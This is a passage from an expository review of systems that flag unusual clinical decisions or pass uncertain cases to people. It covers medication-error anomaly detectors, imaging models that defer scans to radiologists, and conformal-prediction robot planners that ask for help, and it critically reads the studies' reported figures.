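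Even in the lowest-scoring group, 25% of the alerts were useful. These alerts scored below 0.2, which means that the model gave the doctor's decision a probability above 80% on at least one of the two mornings. Such a decision can still be unusual compared with other decisions about the same drug. If a drug is rarely prescribed, the model gives nearly every patient a probability of perhaps 99% of going without it. A patient for whom that probability is only 80% is then among the most likely to need the drug.

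The reviewers often disagreed with each other. Two doctors in the same group agreed on whether an alert was useful for 59% to 80% of alerts, depending on the pair. Their Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, ranged from 0.18 to 0.60. Some of the "false" alarms were therefore cases on which competent doctors differ.

Hauskrecht and his colleagues compare their results favourably with the override rates for drug-safety software, but the comparison probably makes their system look too good. They were more likely to select alerts with high scores, and the reviewers read them away from the ward, whereas a busy doctor may override a correct alert. The study also doesn't estimate how many errors the system missed, since nobody reviewed the decisions it did not flag.

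In a later test on 24,658 intensive care admissions, described in *Data-driven identification of unusual clinical actions in the ICU*, Hauskrecht, Visweswaran and colleagues set the threshold for each order so that its alert rate would be no more than 5% of the rate at which doctors normally place it. For example, if doctors give a drug on 40% of patient-days, the system may raise an alert about its omission on up to 2% of all patient-days. Sixteen doctors reviewed 400 alerts, and 52% of the alerts at this setting were correct (66% for tests, 44% for drugs). The group estimated that the system would raise 0.55 to 0.95 alerts per patient per day, which is 11 to 19 a day in a unit with 20 patients, about half of them false.

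### A commercial system in use

MedAware, an Israeli company, sells a system that applies the same idea to prescriptions. In *Screening for medication errors using an outlier detection system*, Schiff, Volk, Volodarskaya and colleagues (2017) ran it on the records of 747,985 outpatients. It produced 15,693 alerts, about two for every hundred patients. The researchers compared 300 of the alerts with the patients' charts and found that about three quarters pointed to a possible error. Hêche, Ferdowsi and colleagues (2026) report in *Machine learning for medication error detection*, a review of 22 studies, that a quarter of the valid alerts had low clinical value. That leaves about 57% of all alerts as both valid and of at least medium value. The 2017 study used old records, so it could not show whether doctors would have changed anything.

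A second analysis of outpatient records from two academic medical centres compared MedAware with the rule-based software already in use there. In *Using a Machine Learning System to Identify and Prevent Medication Prescribing Errors*, Rozenblum, Rodriguez-Monguio and colleagues (2020) found that the existing software would not have raised 68.2% of MedAware's 10,668 alerts. Of 300 sampled alerts, 79.7% were clinically valid.

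Segal, Segev and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing drug prescription errors and adverse drug events*, report the system's main test on a working medical ward, which ran for 16 months at Sheba Medical Center in Israel, on top of the rule-based software. The system raised alerts on 0.4% of medication orders, or only about four alerts a week. The ward's own staff judged 85% of the alerts clinically valid and 80% useful, and 43% led to changes in later orders. Nagata, Tsuji and colleagues (2021), in *Detection of overdose and underdose prescriptions*, report that the study covered 78,017 prescriptions and produced 282 alerts, and that doctors stopped or changed 135 prescriptions. That would be 48% of alerts, compared with 43% in the study's abstract.

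Sixty percent of the alerts came after the ward had dispensed the drug. The prescription had been ordinary when the doctor wrote it, but then the patient's condition changed, for instance in blood pressure or another vital sign. In terms of P(y | x), the decision y stayed the same while the situation x changed. A monitor that checked each prescription only when it was ordered would have missed these cases. The Pittsburgh system would also have caught such a change, but about a day later, because it rescores the drugs each day and then waits for the second score.

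MedAware had a part in this evidence. In BioSpace's *Sheba Medical Bolsters Patient Safety Practices With MedAware®'s Medication Safety Platform*, a press release, Gadi Segal, who led the study and heads the ward, says his hospital worked with MedAware to adapt the system to its patients and practice patterns. MedAware's website includes praise from David Bates, a co-author of both outpatient studies. Nagata and colleagues note that the ward study does not explain the machine learning process, probably for commercial reasons, which makes the study hard for others to repeat. None of this shows that the figures are wrong, but a trial with outside reviewers who did not know which system had raised each alert would be more convincing.

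### Fewer alerts and fewer corrections

MedAware has published percentages from the Sheba study for both systems. The last three rows of the table apply those percentages to the 78,017 prescriptions. This assumes that both alert rates are percentages of the same set of prescriptions.

| | Rule-based system | MedAware |
|---|---|---|
| Alert rate | 37.1% | 0.4% |
| Alerts judged clinically relevant | 16% | 85% |
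| Alerts that changed prescribing | 5.3% | 43% |
| Number of alerts | about 28,900 | 282 |
| Relevant alerts | about 4,600 | about 240 |
| Changes | about 1,500 | about 120 |

The rule-based system would have given doctors about 60 alerts a day, and they would have had to deal with 19 for each change they made. With MedAware, they dealt with two or three per change, which makes alert fatigue much less likely.

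But the rule-based system would have led to about twelve times as many changes in total. Bonesteel, Saunders and colleagues write in *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* (2026) that MedAware "caused over 8 times as many prescribing changes" as the old system. The percentages support that claim per alert (43% against 5.3%), but not for the ward as a whole. Some of the 1,500 changes may have been trivial, and the published figures don't show how much harm either system prevented, but they give no reason to switch the rules off. The existing software would not have raised most of MedAware's alerts in the outpatient records, so the two kinds of check seem to work better together.

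### Unusual decisions that were right

All these systems are based on the assumption that unusual care is wrong often enough to justify an alert. Some unusual care is deliberate, as Visweswaran, Mezger and colleagues (2010) acknowledge in *Identifying Deviations from Usual Medical Care using a Statistical Approach*, an earlier study by the Pittsburgh group. In one case from the 2013 evaluation, the system flagged that a patient was not getting heparin two days after heart surgery. Patients normally get heparin at that stage to prevent blood clots, but this patient was bleeding and on the way back to the operating theatre, so heparin would have been dangerous. Only the doctors' written notes mentioned the bleeding, and the model did not use them.

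In another false alarm, the system recommended stopping warfarin, a second anti-clotting drug, because a blood test showed a strong effect, though it was not too strong for someone with a mechanical heart valve. Other false alarms arose because a doctor had used a less common alternative to the usual drug. The Pittsburgh models evaluate each order separately, so a patient who gets a substitute can look like one who gets nothing.

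Looking at all of a patient's drugs together may help a model identify unusual prescriptions. In *Comparison of pharmacist evaluation of medication orders with predictions of a machine learning model* (Hogue, Chen and colleagues, 2020), 25 hospital pharmacists labeled 12,471 medication orders and 1,356 complete medication profiles as typical or atypical. The model performed poorly on single orders and satisfactorily on profiles, but the pharmacists still considered it a useful screening tool. Such a model can more easily predict whether an order is typical than whether it is wrong.

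The difference between unusual and wrong prescriptions also matters in research. *Associations of physicians' prescribing experience, work hours, and workload with prescription errors* (Leviatan, Oberman and colleagues, 2020) examines whether inexperience, long shifts and workload make doctors err, and counts a machine learning system's flags as "presumed medication errors". This measure can overstate the errors of doctors who treat unusual patients.

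### Bad habits and new treatments

As with the banned painkiller, a model fitted to past decisions also learns the repeated errors in them. If doctors make a certain error with a fraction q of similar patients, a well-fitted model gives that error a probability of q and an anomaly score of 1 − q. With a threshold of 0.8, the monitor flags the error only if q is below 0.2. Suppose doctors forget a recommended drug for 60% of the patients who need it. Forgetting it scores 0.4 and prescribing it scores 0.6, so the correct decision gets a higher anomaly score than the error. If doctors forget the drug for 85% of these patients, prescribing it scores 0.85 and the monitor flags the correct decision.

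More records from the same hospital do not help, because they contain the same habit. Records from other hospitals might help, but they bring in different habits and different patients. *Assessing the International Transferability of a Machine Learning Model* (Chin, Song and colleagues, 2021) studied how well a model for detecting medication errors transfers between countries. According to Hêche and colleagues, the model caught 56% to 79% of the errors in 596 expert-reviewed cases and correctly passed 87% to 93% of the cases without errors. This is one of the few such studies to report any figure for missed errors. For most systems that learn without labelled errors, researchers have reported only how many alerts were right.

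Changes in practice cause the opposite problem. For example, a new guideline might replace drug A with drug B, and every doctor but one might switch on the same day. If the hospital refits its model each month to the last two years of records, the monitor will at first flag every correct prescription of drug B, because the records contain only drug A. With a threshold of 0.8, these false alarms stop when drug B makes up a fifth of the records, after nearly five months. The doctor who still prescribes drug A gets no alert until drug A's share falls below a fifth, which takes more than 19 months. Fitting the model to a shorter period of records would reduce both delays, but it would leave fewer examples of rare situations.

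Hospitals can write a rule for a known change or a known bad habit. Researchers quoted in Healthcare IT News' *Machine learning-based CDS can accurately intercept Rx errors, study finds* combined a learned model with rules for a similar reason, and they list "not overfitting errors" among the advantages. However, the rules cover only the mistakes that somebody has noticed.

Another remedy is to train the model on corrections instead of usual practice. Hêche and colleagues describe a system by Johns and colleagues (2025) in Strasbourg, which was trained on about two million records to identify prescriptions that pharmacists had intervened on. It caught 46% of those cases, and about 78% of its flags were right, judging by its reported scores. Such a model can flag a mistake that most doctors make if pharmacists regularly correct it, but it misses mistakes that pharmacists also overlook.

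Learning from corrections does not remove the problem of rare errors either. In the same review, a model by Sato and colleagues (2023) that checked doses of the steroid prednisolone caught 95% of the prescriptions that needed changing, but only 1.3% of its flags were correct, or about 76 false alarms for each correct flag.

### Recent trials and orders from AI systems

Recent trials focus more on what happens after an alert. The review by Hêche and colleagues includes a study by Li, Shang and colleagues (2025) of orthopaedic surgery patients in Taiyuan, China, in which use of a model was associated with lower costs and shorter hospital stays. In *Pharmacist-led surgical medicines prescription optimization and prediction service improves patient outcomes*, a single-hospital study from 2025, the share of pharmacists' recommendations that were accepted rose from 43.9% to 71.3% after the hospital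 introduced a model. The model's alerts went to a pharmacist, who could discard false alarms before advising the doctor. Neither result separates the effect of the model from that of the pharmacists' extra attention.

None of the 22 studies in the review, which covers work published up to April 2025, checked orders that an AI system had proposed. Only one study used a large language model, and it used the model to check orders in 18 invented cases. Results from checking doctors' orders may not carry over to AI systems. If developers train a prescribing system on a hospital's past orders, it will probably repeat the common mistakes in them, and an expectation model fitted to the same orders will fail to flag those mistakes. An isolated mistake, such as ordering ten times the usual dose, would be easier to catch because it is rare in the records.

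## Imaging systems that pass uncertain scans to radiologists

Some AI systems now read X-rays, mammograms and other scans. A hospital can let such a system decide the clear cases and pass the rest to a radiologist, a doctor who specialises in interpreting scans. Designers have three main ways to choose which scans to pass on. They can use the system's confidence in its reading, add a detector for out-of-distribution inputs (scans unlike those the system was trained on), or estimate whether the system or the radiologist is more likely to be right, which is called learning to defer.

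### Abstaining on one condition at a time

A chest X-ray can show several conditions at once, so an AI system usually gives a separate probability for each. Aperstein, Tzahar and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-pathology Chest X-ray Classification with Rejection Mechanisms*, let a neural network abstain on one condition and still answer for the others. One of their measures of doubt was entropy, which for a yes-or-no question is

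H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p),

where p is the network's probability that the patient has the condition. Entropy is the average surprise on learning the truth, if p is correct. It is 1 bit at p = 0.5, 0.47 bits at 0.9 and 0.08 bits at 0.99. This check needs no second model, because the network's own probabilities serve as the expectation model.

The group set the threshold so that the network kept a chosen share of its predictions, known as the coverage. They tried both a single threshold for all conditions and a separate one for each.

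A later version of the study appeared in *Scientific Reports*. Yesil (2026) reports in *AI Refuses Unclear Chest X-Rays to Cut Errors* that the network's balanced error, the average of the error rates on patients with and without the condition, fell by 25–36% on four conditions at 70% coverage, which left the other 30% of predictions to radiologists. Yesil also reports that balanced accuracy rose by 0.07 to 0.09. *Selective Multipathology Chest X-Ray Classification via Rejection Mechanisms* (2026), a revised manuscript from June, gives a wider range of 0.04 to 0.09 on 11,212 images and reports gains on two other public collections.

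The error reduction applies only to the predictions that the network kept. Whether a hospital would make fewer errors overall depends on how well its radiologists judge the other 30%, which are probably harder than average. Radiologists might also have to review more than 30% of the X-rays, because the network checks each X-ray for four conditions and can abstain on any of them. If it abstained on each condition independently, 76% of X-rays (1 − 0.7⁴) would need review for at least one condition. Abstentions on the same X-ray probably tend to occur together, which would lower that share, but not below 30%.

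Other designers train the network to abstain. *AdURA-Net* (2026) describes a chest X-ray model that can answer "uncertain". When the model gave a confident answer, it was right 95.28% of the time, but it recognised only 46.75% of the cases labelled uncertain in the dataset. *DEGRE* instead uses a small network trained to predict errors from several models' average confidence and how much they disagree. On twelve imaging benchmarks, this reduced the error rate, averaged over all levels of coverage, by 68.2% compared with a standard combination of models.

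### Confident errors on unfamiliar scans

A confidence threshold is only as reliable as the model's confidence scores. *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification* cites work by Guo and colleagues showing that modern neural networks are systematically overconfident.

Confidence rules can work much less well on unfamiliar scans. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* tested one on images from inside the digestive tract. When the training and test images were a random split of the same collection, the network was right on all of the 25% of images about which it was most confident. When the image resolution changed, it was right on 68.3% of all images and 85.2% of its most confident 25%. Even with the other three quarters handed over for review, the network missed 39% of the abnormal images in the quarter it kept. These figures imply that about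 18% of its "normal" answers in that quarter were wrong.

*Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) reports that the developers' radiology model confidently labelled an apple-shaped object in a synthetic X-ray as a prosthesis, the closest thing it had learned to recognise. A system that refers only low-confidence scans to radiologists would not refer a scan like this.

### Detectors for unfamiliar scans

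An input detector is meant to catch such scans before the AI system's answer takes effect. This is fairly easy when the image is clearly the wrong kind. *A Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Framework for Brain Tumor MRI Classification* (2026) reports 99% accuracy on 50 brain MRI scans mixed with 50 photographs, X-rays and other foreign images. The detector's one mistake was a false alarm on an MRI scan. The test did not include brain CT scans or damaged MRI images, which look much more like usable brain MRI scans.

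Users want to know whether an image comes from a different source than the training data, but Li and colleagues argue that most detectors meant to flag such images measure something else. Detectors based on confidence measure how uncertain the classifier's choice of label is, and those based on the network's features measure how far an image's features are from those seen in training.

A photograph that shows several objects may be familiar to a classifier and still leave it unsure which object to name. In tests by Li and colleagues, unfamiliar images received lower confidence scores than these familiar ones only about 60% of the time, little better than chance. Confident errors were also common. Confidence thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones, averaged over 14 networks and several test sets.

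They also tested the usual remedies. One is to give the classifier an extra class for "anything else". They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It could identify bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Another is to train the network to be unsure about a large set of unrelated images. This reduced its accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects in altered images, such as noisy ones. Larger models did better, but the improvement with size was slow.

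Modelling the probability of the images themselves, P(x), does not solve the problem either. Suppose a measurement follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for familiar scans and on 2 for unfamiliar ones. Values of −2 and +2 are equally improbable for a familiar scan, so a detector based on P(x) gives them the same score. But −2 is about 400 times as probable for a familiar scan as for an unfamiliar one, while +2 is about seven times as probable for an unfamiliar scan. Telling the two values apart requires information about what unfamiliar scans look like. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) adds that image-generating models often assign higher probabilities to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones.

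Researchers have only partly answered the critique. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found that one widely used test was faulty because its "unfamiliar" images included a class from the training data. Correcting this raised a detector's score from 0.326 to 0.911, so some poor results are due to faulty tests. But the paper presents this finding as complementary to the critique, and it also found a gap between ordinary detectors and those that have seen examples of the unfamiliar images.

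Unusual images may also be easier to detect in medical imaging than in ordinary photography. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) points out that hospitals take scans under standard conditions, with little variation in angle or lighting, so separating retinal photographs from other images may be fairly simple. Narrowing what a detector looks for also helps. *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation* (2025) describes a filter for lung CT scans that targets specific problems, such as a different lung disease, instead of every possible change. This fits the critique by Li and colleagues, who accept that a detector can work if its training examples represent the images it will receive.

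Confusing an ambiguous scan with an unfamiliar one also does less harm when both go to a person. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) found that when an AI system was trained on partly wrong labels, its low-confidence errors on familiar images received scores much like those of unfamiliar images. A radiologist should probably see both. This argument does not cover confident errors such as the apple, and it does not justify flagging scans that the AI system can read correctly. A hospital that buys a new scanner would normally prefer an AI system that can read the new images to one that sends them all to a radiologist.

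### Putting the detector's errors into the risk estimate

Detectors make mistakes, so the share of scans they flag is not the same as the share that is unfamiliar. *Probabilistic Runtime Verification, Evaluation and Risk Assessment of Visual Deep Learning Systems* (Torpmann-Hagen, Halvorsen and colleagues, 2025) corrects for this, then estimates the cost of the whole system with an event tree, a method engineers use to assess risks in nuclear plants and aircraft. The tree divides cases into possible events, and multiplying the probabilities along a branch gives the probability of the outcome at its end.

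Let p be the true share of unfamiliar scans, TPR the share of these that the detector flags, and TNR the share of familiar scans that it passes. The share of all scans that it flags is then

t = TPR · p + (1 − TNR)(1 − p), so p = (t − (1 − TNR)) / (TPR + TNR − 1).

If a detector with a TPR of 0.8 and a TNR of 0.9 flags 24% of scans, p is (0.24 − 0.1)/0.7, or 20%.

The group applied the method to a network that outlines polyps (growths in the bowel) in colonoscopy images. The network succeeded on 87% of familiar images and 33% of images from one unfamiliar collection. They estimated the cost at $635 for a correct detection and $6,735 for a missed polyp. A flagged image cost $1,905 if the network would have been wrong and $1,955 if it would have been right. Always using a doctor cost about $1,925. The table combines these figures with the detector above and assumes the network is equally accurate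 on flagged and unflagged images.

| Branch | Share of images | Average cost | Contribution to total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar, flagged | 16% | $1,922 | $307 |
| Unfamiliar, not flagged | 4% | $4,722 | $189 |
| Familiar, flagged | 8% | $1,949 | $156 |
| Familiar, not flagged | 72% | $1,428 | $1,028 |
| All | 100% | | $1,680 |

This system costs $1,680 per patient, which is less than always using a doctor. Without the detector, the network would cost $2,087, more than using a doctor alone. In the group's simulation, the network without a detector became more expensive than full manual review once about 40% of images were unfamiliar. With a detector, this happened at about 90%. The group based the costs largely on American figures and offers them only as an illustration.

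The result depends heavily on which unfamiliar images the designers use to measure accuracy. On another collection, the network succeeded on 71% of images, which would reduce the detector's savings from about $400 per patient to about $30. The correction for p becomes unstable when TPR and TNR add up to only slightly more than 1, because it divides by a number close to zero. It also assumes that both rates stay constant, although a detector may catch one kind of unfamiliar image much more often than another.

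### CoDoC and learning to defer

An AI system's uncertainty is a reason to escalate a case only if the clinician would do better. CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow) is designed to learn when the clinician would. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) first described it in a preprint, *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, and *Nature Medicine* published a version in July 2023. Most of the researchers worked at Google or DeepMind.

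CoDoC's only input is the score z that an existing AI system has given the scan, so a hospital can use it with a commercial product that the hospital is not allowed to modify. It learns from past cases for which the hospital has the score, the clinician's reading and the true diagnosis.

In breast screening, "recall" means inviting a woman back for more tests. Suppose the AI system would not recall a woman with score z. Deferring to the clinician helps if the clinician recalls a woman with cancer, and does harm if the clinician recalls a healthy one. CoDoC therefore defers when

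λ · P(z, clinician recalls | cancer) > (1 − λ) · P(z, clinician recalls | healthy),

where λ is the weight that the designers give to finding cancers, as opposed to sparing healthy women a recall. For scores at which the AI system would recall the woman, the benefit comes from healthy women whom the clinician would not recall, and the harm from cancers that the clinician would miss.

Because cancers are rare, few past cases may fall near any given score, and many thresholds may fit them equally well. CoDoC smooths the estimates, so each one also draws on cases with similar scores. This worked better than a direct search for the best thresholds when there were fewer than 1,000 past cases, but the two methods gave nearly identical results with large sets.

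The main test used records of 25,856 women screened in England, where two people read each mammogram and a third may settle disagreements. Dvijotham and colleagues report 25% fewer false positives than this double reading, with no loss in cancer detection and 66% less work for clinicians. Human readings per case fell from 2.1 to 0.7. In the preprint, however, specificity (the share of healthy women not recalled) rose from 96.1% to 96.9%, which is a reduction in false positives of about a fifth rather than a quarter.

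The group also tested CoDoC with five commercial systems that select people for tuberculosis tests from chest X-rays. CoDoC reduced false positives by 5–15% for three of them. To find out why the other two did not improve, the researchers let CoDoC use up to ten ranges of scores for deferral and trained it on the test cases. Even with these advantages, it hardly did better than either AI system alone. These two systems were much more accurate than the radiologists, and their scores did not show where the radiologists would have been right instead. A hospital can run the same check on its own records before it pays for reviews.

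All these results come from old records, and Google DeepMind (2023) describes the medical settings as hypothetical. The clinicians had read a normal mix of cases, and they might perform differently if they saw only those an AI system had passed to them.

Other researchers have since applied the idea to liver scans. In *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, the AI model was better at diagnosing early scarring and radiologists were better at diagnosing advanced scarring (cirrhosis). A system that chose between them reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by 73.7–92.0%.

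### When patients or equipment change

Learning to defer uses past cases to estimate whether the AI system or the radiologist is more likely to be right, so its estimates can fail when patients, scanners or readers change. Dvijotham and colleagues tried a mammography system on a new American population, and its accuracy dropped. After they retrained CoDoC on local cases, the AI system and radiologists together did better than either the AI system alone or a single radiologist, with 55% fewer human readings. As few as 40 local cases were enough for an improvement. Before retraining, a hospital must notice the change and obtain confirmed diagnoses for the local cases.

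*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's mammography system performed well on 115,973 past mammograms from five British screening services. When the researchers then ran it live on 9,266 cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect care, the incoming data differed enough from the earlier data that they had to reset the thresholds.

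*Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration* (Pearson, 2024) proposes two ways to make learning to defer more cautious. The first multiplies the classifier's raw scores by an estimate of how common similar inputs were in training. For an unfamiliar input this factor is small, which pushes the probabilities of the possible answers closer together. The estimate of each expert's accuracy also moves towards that expert's past average. The second method checks the input before it reaches the deferral model. If the input is too unusual for every known class, it goes straight to a person. Otherwise, learning to defer chooses who decides. Pearson reports that both methods did better than existing ones, but the tests used synthetic bank-fraud data. Both methods also depend on estimating how common an input is, which Li and colleagues consider an unreliable guide to whether it is unfamiliar.

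### PRAIM and the reversed roles of its safety net

The largest test of this kind of system in routine care is PRAIM, a study of breast screening in Germany. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women aged 50 to 69 screened at 12 sites from July 2021 to February 2023. Two radiologists read each woman's mammograms independently. If either found something suspicious, a consensus conference decided whether to recall her.

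The AI system, made by the Berlin company Vara, gave an answer only when its confidence was high. It tagged the least suspicious examinations "normal" in the radiologists' worklist, and designers set the threshold for this tag to cover about 60% of cases. A separate model, the safety net, picked out the most suspicious 1.5%, and the remaining cases were neither tagged "normal" nor picked out by the safety net.

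The safety net reverses the usual roles by having the AI system check the radiologist's decision. The radiologist first reads the images without the system's advice. If the radiologist finds nothing suspicious but the system does, an alert marks the suspicious area, and the radiologist can change the reading or keep it. The alert prompts a second look without delaying ordinary cases. Because it comes after the radiologist's own judgement, it also limits automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily).

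Radiologists used the AI system for 260,739 women, and the safety net showed them 2,233 alerts. They accepted 1,077 of these, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. About 9% of the alerts led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with 0.6% of all examinations. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were false alarms, because some of the women may have had cancers that appeared later. Eisemann and colleagues planned to check for these after two to three years.

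| Per 1,000 women, after adjustment | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The detection rate was 17.6% higher with AI (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%), and the difference in recalls was too small to rule out chance. More than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that does not always become dangerous, so some of the gain may be overdiagnosis (detecting cancers that would never have caused harm).

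The comparison also depends on a statistical adjustment, because the radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI system. Some used it to read the cases tagged "normal" and then switched to other software for the rest. Before the adjustment, detection was 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without, and recalls were 44.5 per 1,000 with AI and 38.4 without. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for the AI system's tag and the pair of radiologists, and several other analyses gave similar results. A randomized trial would still give stronger evidence, especially on recalls.

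Radiologists read every examination in the study, including those tagged "normal", on which they spent a median of 16 seconds. They recalled 1,905 of the 154,891 women with this tag in the AI group and found 20 cancers. The researchers calculated that if nobody had read these examinations, the number of readings would have fallen by 56.7%, but the 20 cancers would have been missed. Recalls would have been 15% lower than without AI, and detection would still have been 16.7% higher.

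### Telling radiologists when to ignore the AI system

Kim, Kim, Bahl and Do also used confidence to divide mammograms into three groups, in a study presented at the Radiological Society of North America's conference in late 2026 and described in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026). Their system shows radiologists when a positive AI result is reliable, when a negative one is, and when to rely on their own judgement. Radiologists found 95% of cancers with this guidance (a summary on the same page gives 93%), 73.3% with a standard AI system and 61.7% unaided. Specificity did not differ significantly.

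The test cases probably differed greatly from a normal screening population. Only 66.4% of the mammograms that unaided radiologists judged negative were truly free of cancer. In PRAIM, about six women in 1,000 had a detected cancer. At that rate, even a reader who missed 38% of cancers would be right about more than 99% of negative results. Bahl called for larger studies in more varied populations. Hall does not give the share of mammograms in the uncertain group, so the gain in detection cannot be weighed against how often radiologists had to work without the AI system.

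## Language models that ask for help under a set error limit

In most of the imaging studies, designers chose how many scans to pass to radiologists and then measured the remaining errors. Other designers first choose the highest error rate they will accept, then use labelled examples to calculate a threshold for asking for help that should keep the system within that limit. Researchers have applied this approach to language models that plan a robot's next step and to models that judge content, such as whether a comment is hateful.

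### A robot that asks which bowl

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced a robot planner called KnowNo, short for "know when you don't know". Suppose a person tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. A language model reads the instruction and a list of the objects in view, then writes several possible next steps. The program adds "an option not listed here" and presents the options to the model as a multiple-choice question. Each option's score is the probability that the model gives to its letter.

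These probabilities may be badly wrong, because language models are often overconfident. KnowNo allows for this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses a model's scores to build a set of options with a known chance of containing the right one. It needs a calibration set, which is a collection of past cases that people have labelled with the right option. Each calibration case gets the score

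s = 1 − P(right option | situation),

so a high score means that the model thought the right option improbable. With N calibration cases and an error limit ε, KnowNo sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the one at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. If that score is q, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q in a new situation. If one option is left, the robot carries it out. If several are left, it asks the person to choose.

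With 99 calibration cases and a 10% error limit, q is the 90th smallest score, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. If that score is 0.85, the robot keeps options with a probability of at least 0.15. Suppose the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55, the metal bowl 0.30, and two other options 0.10 and 0.05. The robot keeps both bowls, so it asks which one the person means.

A probability of 0.15 corresponds to a surprise of 2.7 bits, but KnowNo uses it differently from the monitors in earlier sections, which flag a decision because it is improbable. With KnowNo, the robot asks for help because a second decision is also fairly probable, so the method mainly detects ambiguity. If the model assigns a probability of 0.95 to a wrong decision, the robot goes ahead without asking.

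### What the 90% covers

The calculation assumes exchangeability, meaning that the order of the cases carries no information. The new case's score is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100 cases (99 old and one new), so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. When it is, the right option has a probability of at least 0.15 and stays in the set.

This argument does not require the model's probabilities to be accurate. A poor model gives many right options a low probability during calibration, which lowers the cut-off and leaves more options in the set, so the robot asks for help more often. When Ren and colleagues replaced Google's PaLM-2L with GPT-3.5, the share of correct plans stayed at 87%, but the share of cases in which the robot needed help rose from 67% to 86%.

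The 90% is an average over all cases. If three quarters of instructions are clear and the robot gets all of them right, it can get 40% of the vague ones wrong and still meet the limit.

The error limit also applies to the robot and the person together. Suppose the limit allows ten errors in 100 instructions, and the robot asks for help with 60 and acts alone on 40. If all ten errors occur when it acts alone, a quarter of its unassisted actions are wrong. The calculation also assumes that the person always answers correctly, whereas learning-to-defer methods estimate how often the person is right.

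The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 cases, the true rate for any one set typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points. Ren and colleagues therefore used 400 cases and a stricter calculation that gives 99% certainty of reaching the target. To be 99% certain of a rate of at least 85% with this method, a designer has to aim for about 89%.

Tasks with several steps need a further change, because errors add up across steps. With a 10% error rate at each step, five independent steps would all succeed only 59% of the time. KnowNo gives each calibration task a single score, based on the step where the right option had its lowest probability, and uses the resulting cut-off at every step. The error limit then applies to the whole task.

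### How often the robots asked

The group tested KnowNo on a robot arm that sorted toy food according to a person's partly stated preferences, and on a mobile robot in an office kitchen.

| | Sorting food (several steps) | Kitchen (one step) |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 75% | 85% |
| Correct plans | 76% | 87% |
| Tasks completed | 74% | 76% |
| Tasks in which the robot asked for help | 92% | 67% |
| Correct plans without any help | 41% | 62% |

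The plans met both targets, but the kitchen robot completed only 76% of its tasks because it sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan. The guarantee covers the choice of plan and assumes that the robot can execute it.

The robots also asked for help very often. A simpler method assumes the model's probabilities are accurate and adds options until their probabilities sum to a chosen total. For the same share of correct plans, it asked for help even more often, in 81% of kitchen tasks and all of the sorting tasks. Labelling 400 calibration examples took only about an hour and a half for single steps and four hours for longer tasks, so most of the human effort goes into answering the robot's questions.

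### Fewer questions and more suitable ones

Training the planner to produce smaller sets can reduce the number of questions. In *CoFineLLM*, Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) added a training penalty for keeping the most probable wrong option in the set alongside the right one. They tested a small language model in a simulated grid world, where it had to find and move objects. At a 95% target, the model asked for help at 12.7% of steps after ordinary training and at 9.7% after training with the penalty. The share of missions it completed without help rose from 41% to 50%. With both kinds of training, 98.7% of missions had a correct plan, which suggests that the model still asked more often than the limit required.

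A robot may know which hole a block should go into but be unable to insert it, in which case asking a person which hole to use won't help. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops KnowNo's assumption that the robot can carry out any plan. The robot generates ten possible movements and predicts the result of each. One language model describes these results in words, and another compares them with the instruction. Conformal prediction then produces a set of options that may include "none of the above". If the set contains only one movement, the robot carries it out. If it contains several options, the robot asks what the person wants. If it contains only "none of the above", the robot asks the person to take the controls and later trains on the corrections.

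In a test with a cup and two bins, people had to intervene for 6% of the robot's steps, compared with 10% when a person watched and took over at will, and 16% when the robot asked for help whenever several versions of its controller disagreed. Training on the corrections changes how the robot moves, so Yuan and colleagues recalibrate afterwards. With only 40 test cases per task and an 85% target, chance alone could easily shift the measured rate by six points, so the tests cannot show precisely whether the robot met its limit.

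### Alarms while the robot is moving

Many newer robots use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements rather than choosing from a list of options. *SAFE* (2025) reports that such models succeed in 80–90% of attempts at familiar tasks but only 30–60% at new ones. It describes a small network that computes a failure score from the model's internal features throughout the task. If the score crosses a threshold, the robot stops or a person takes over.

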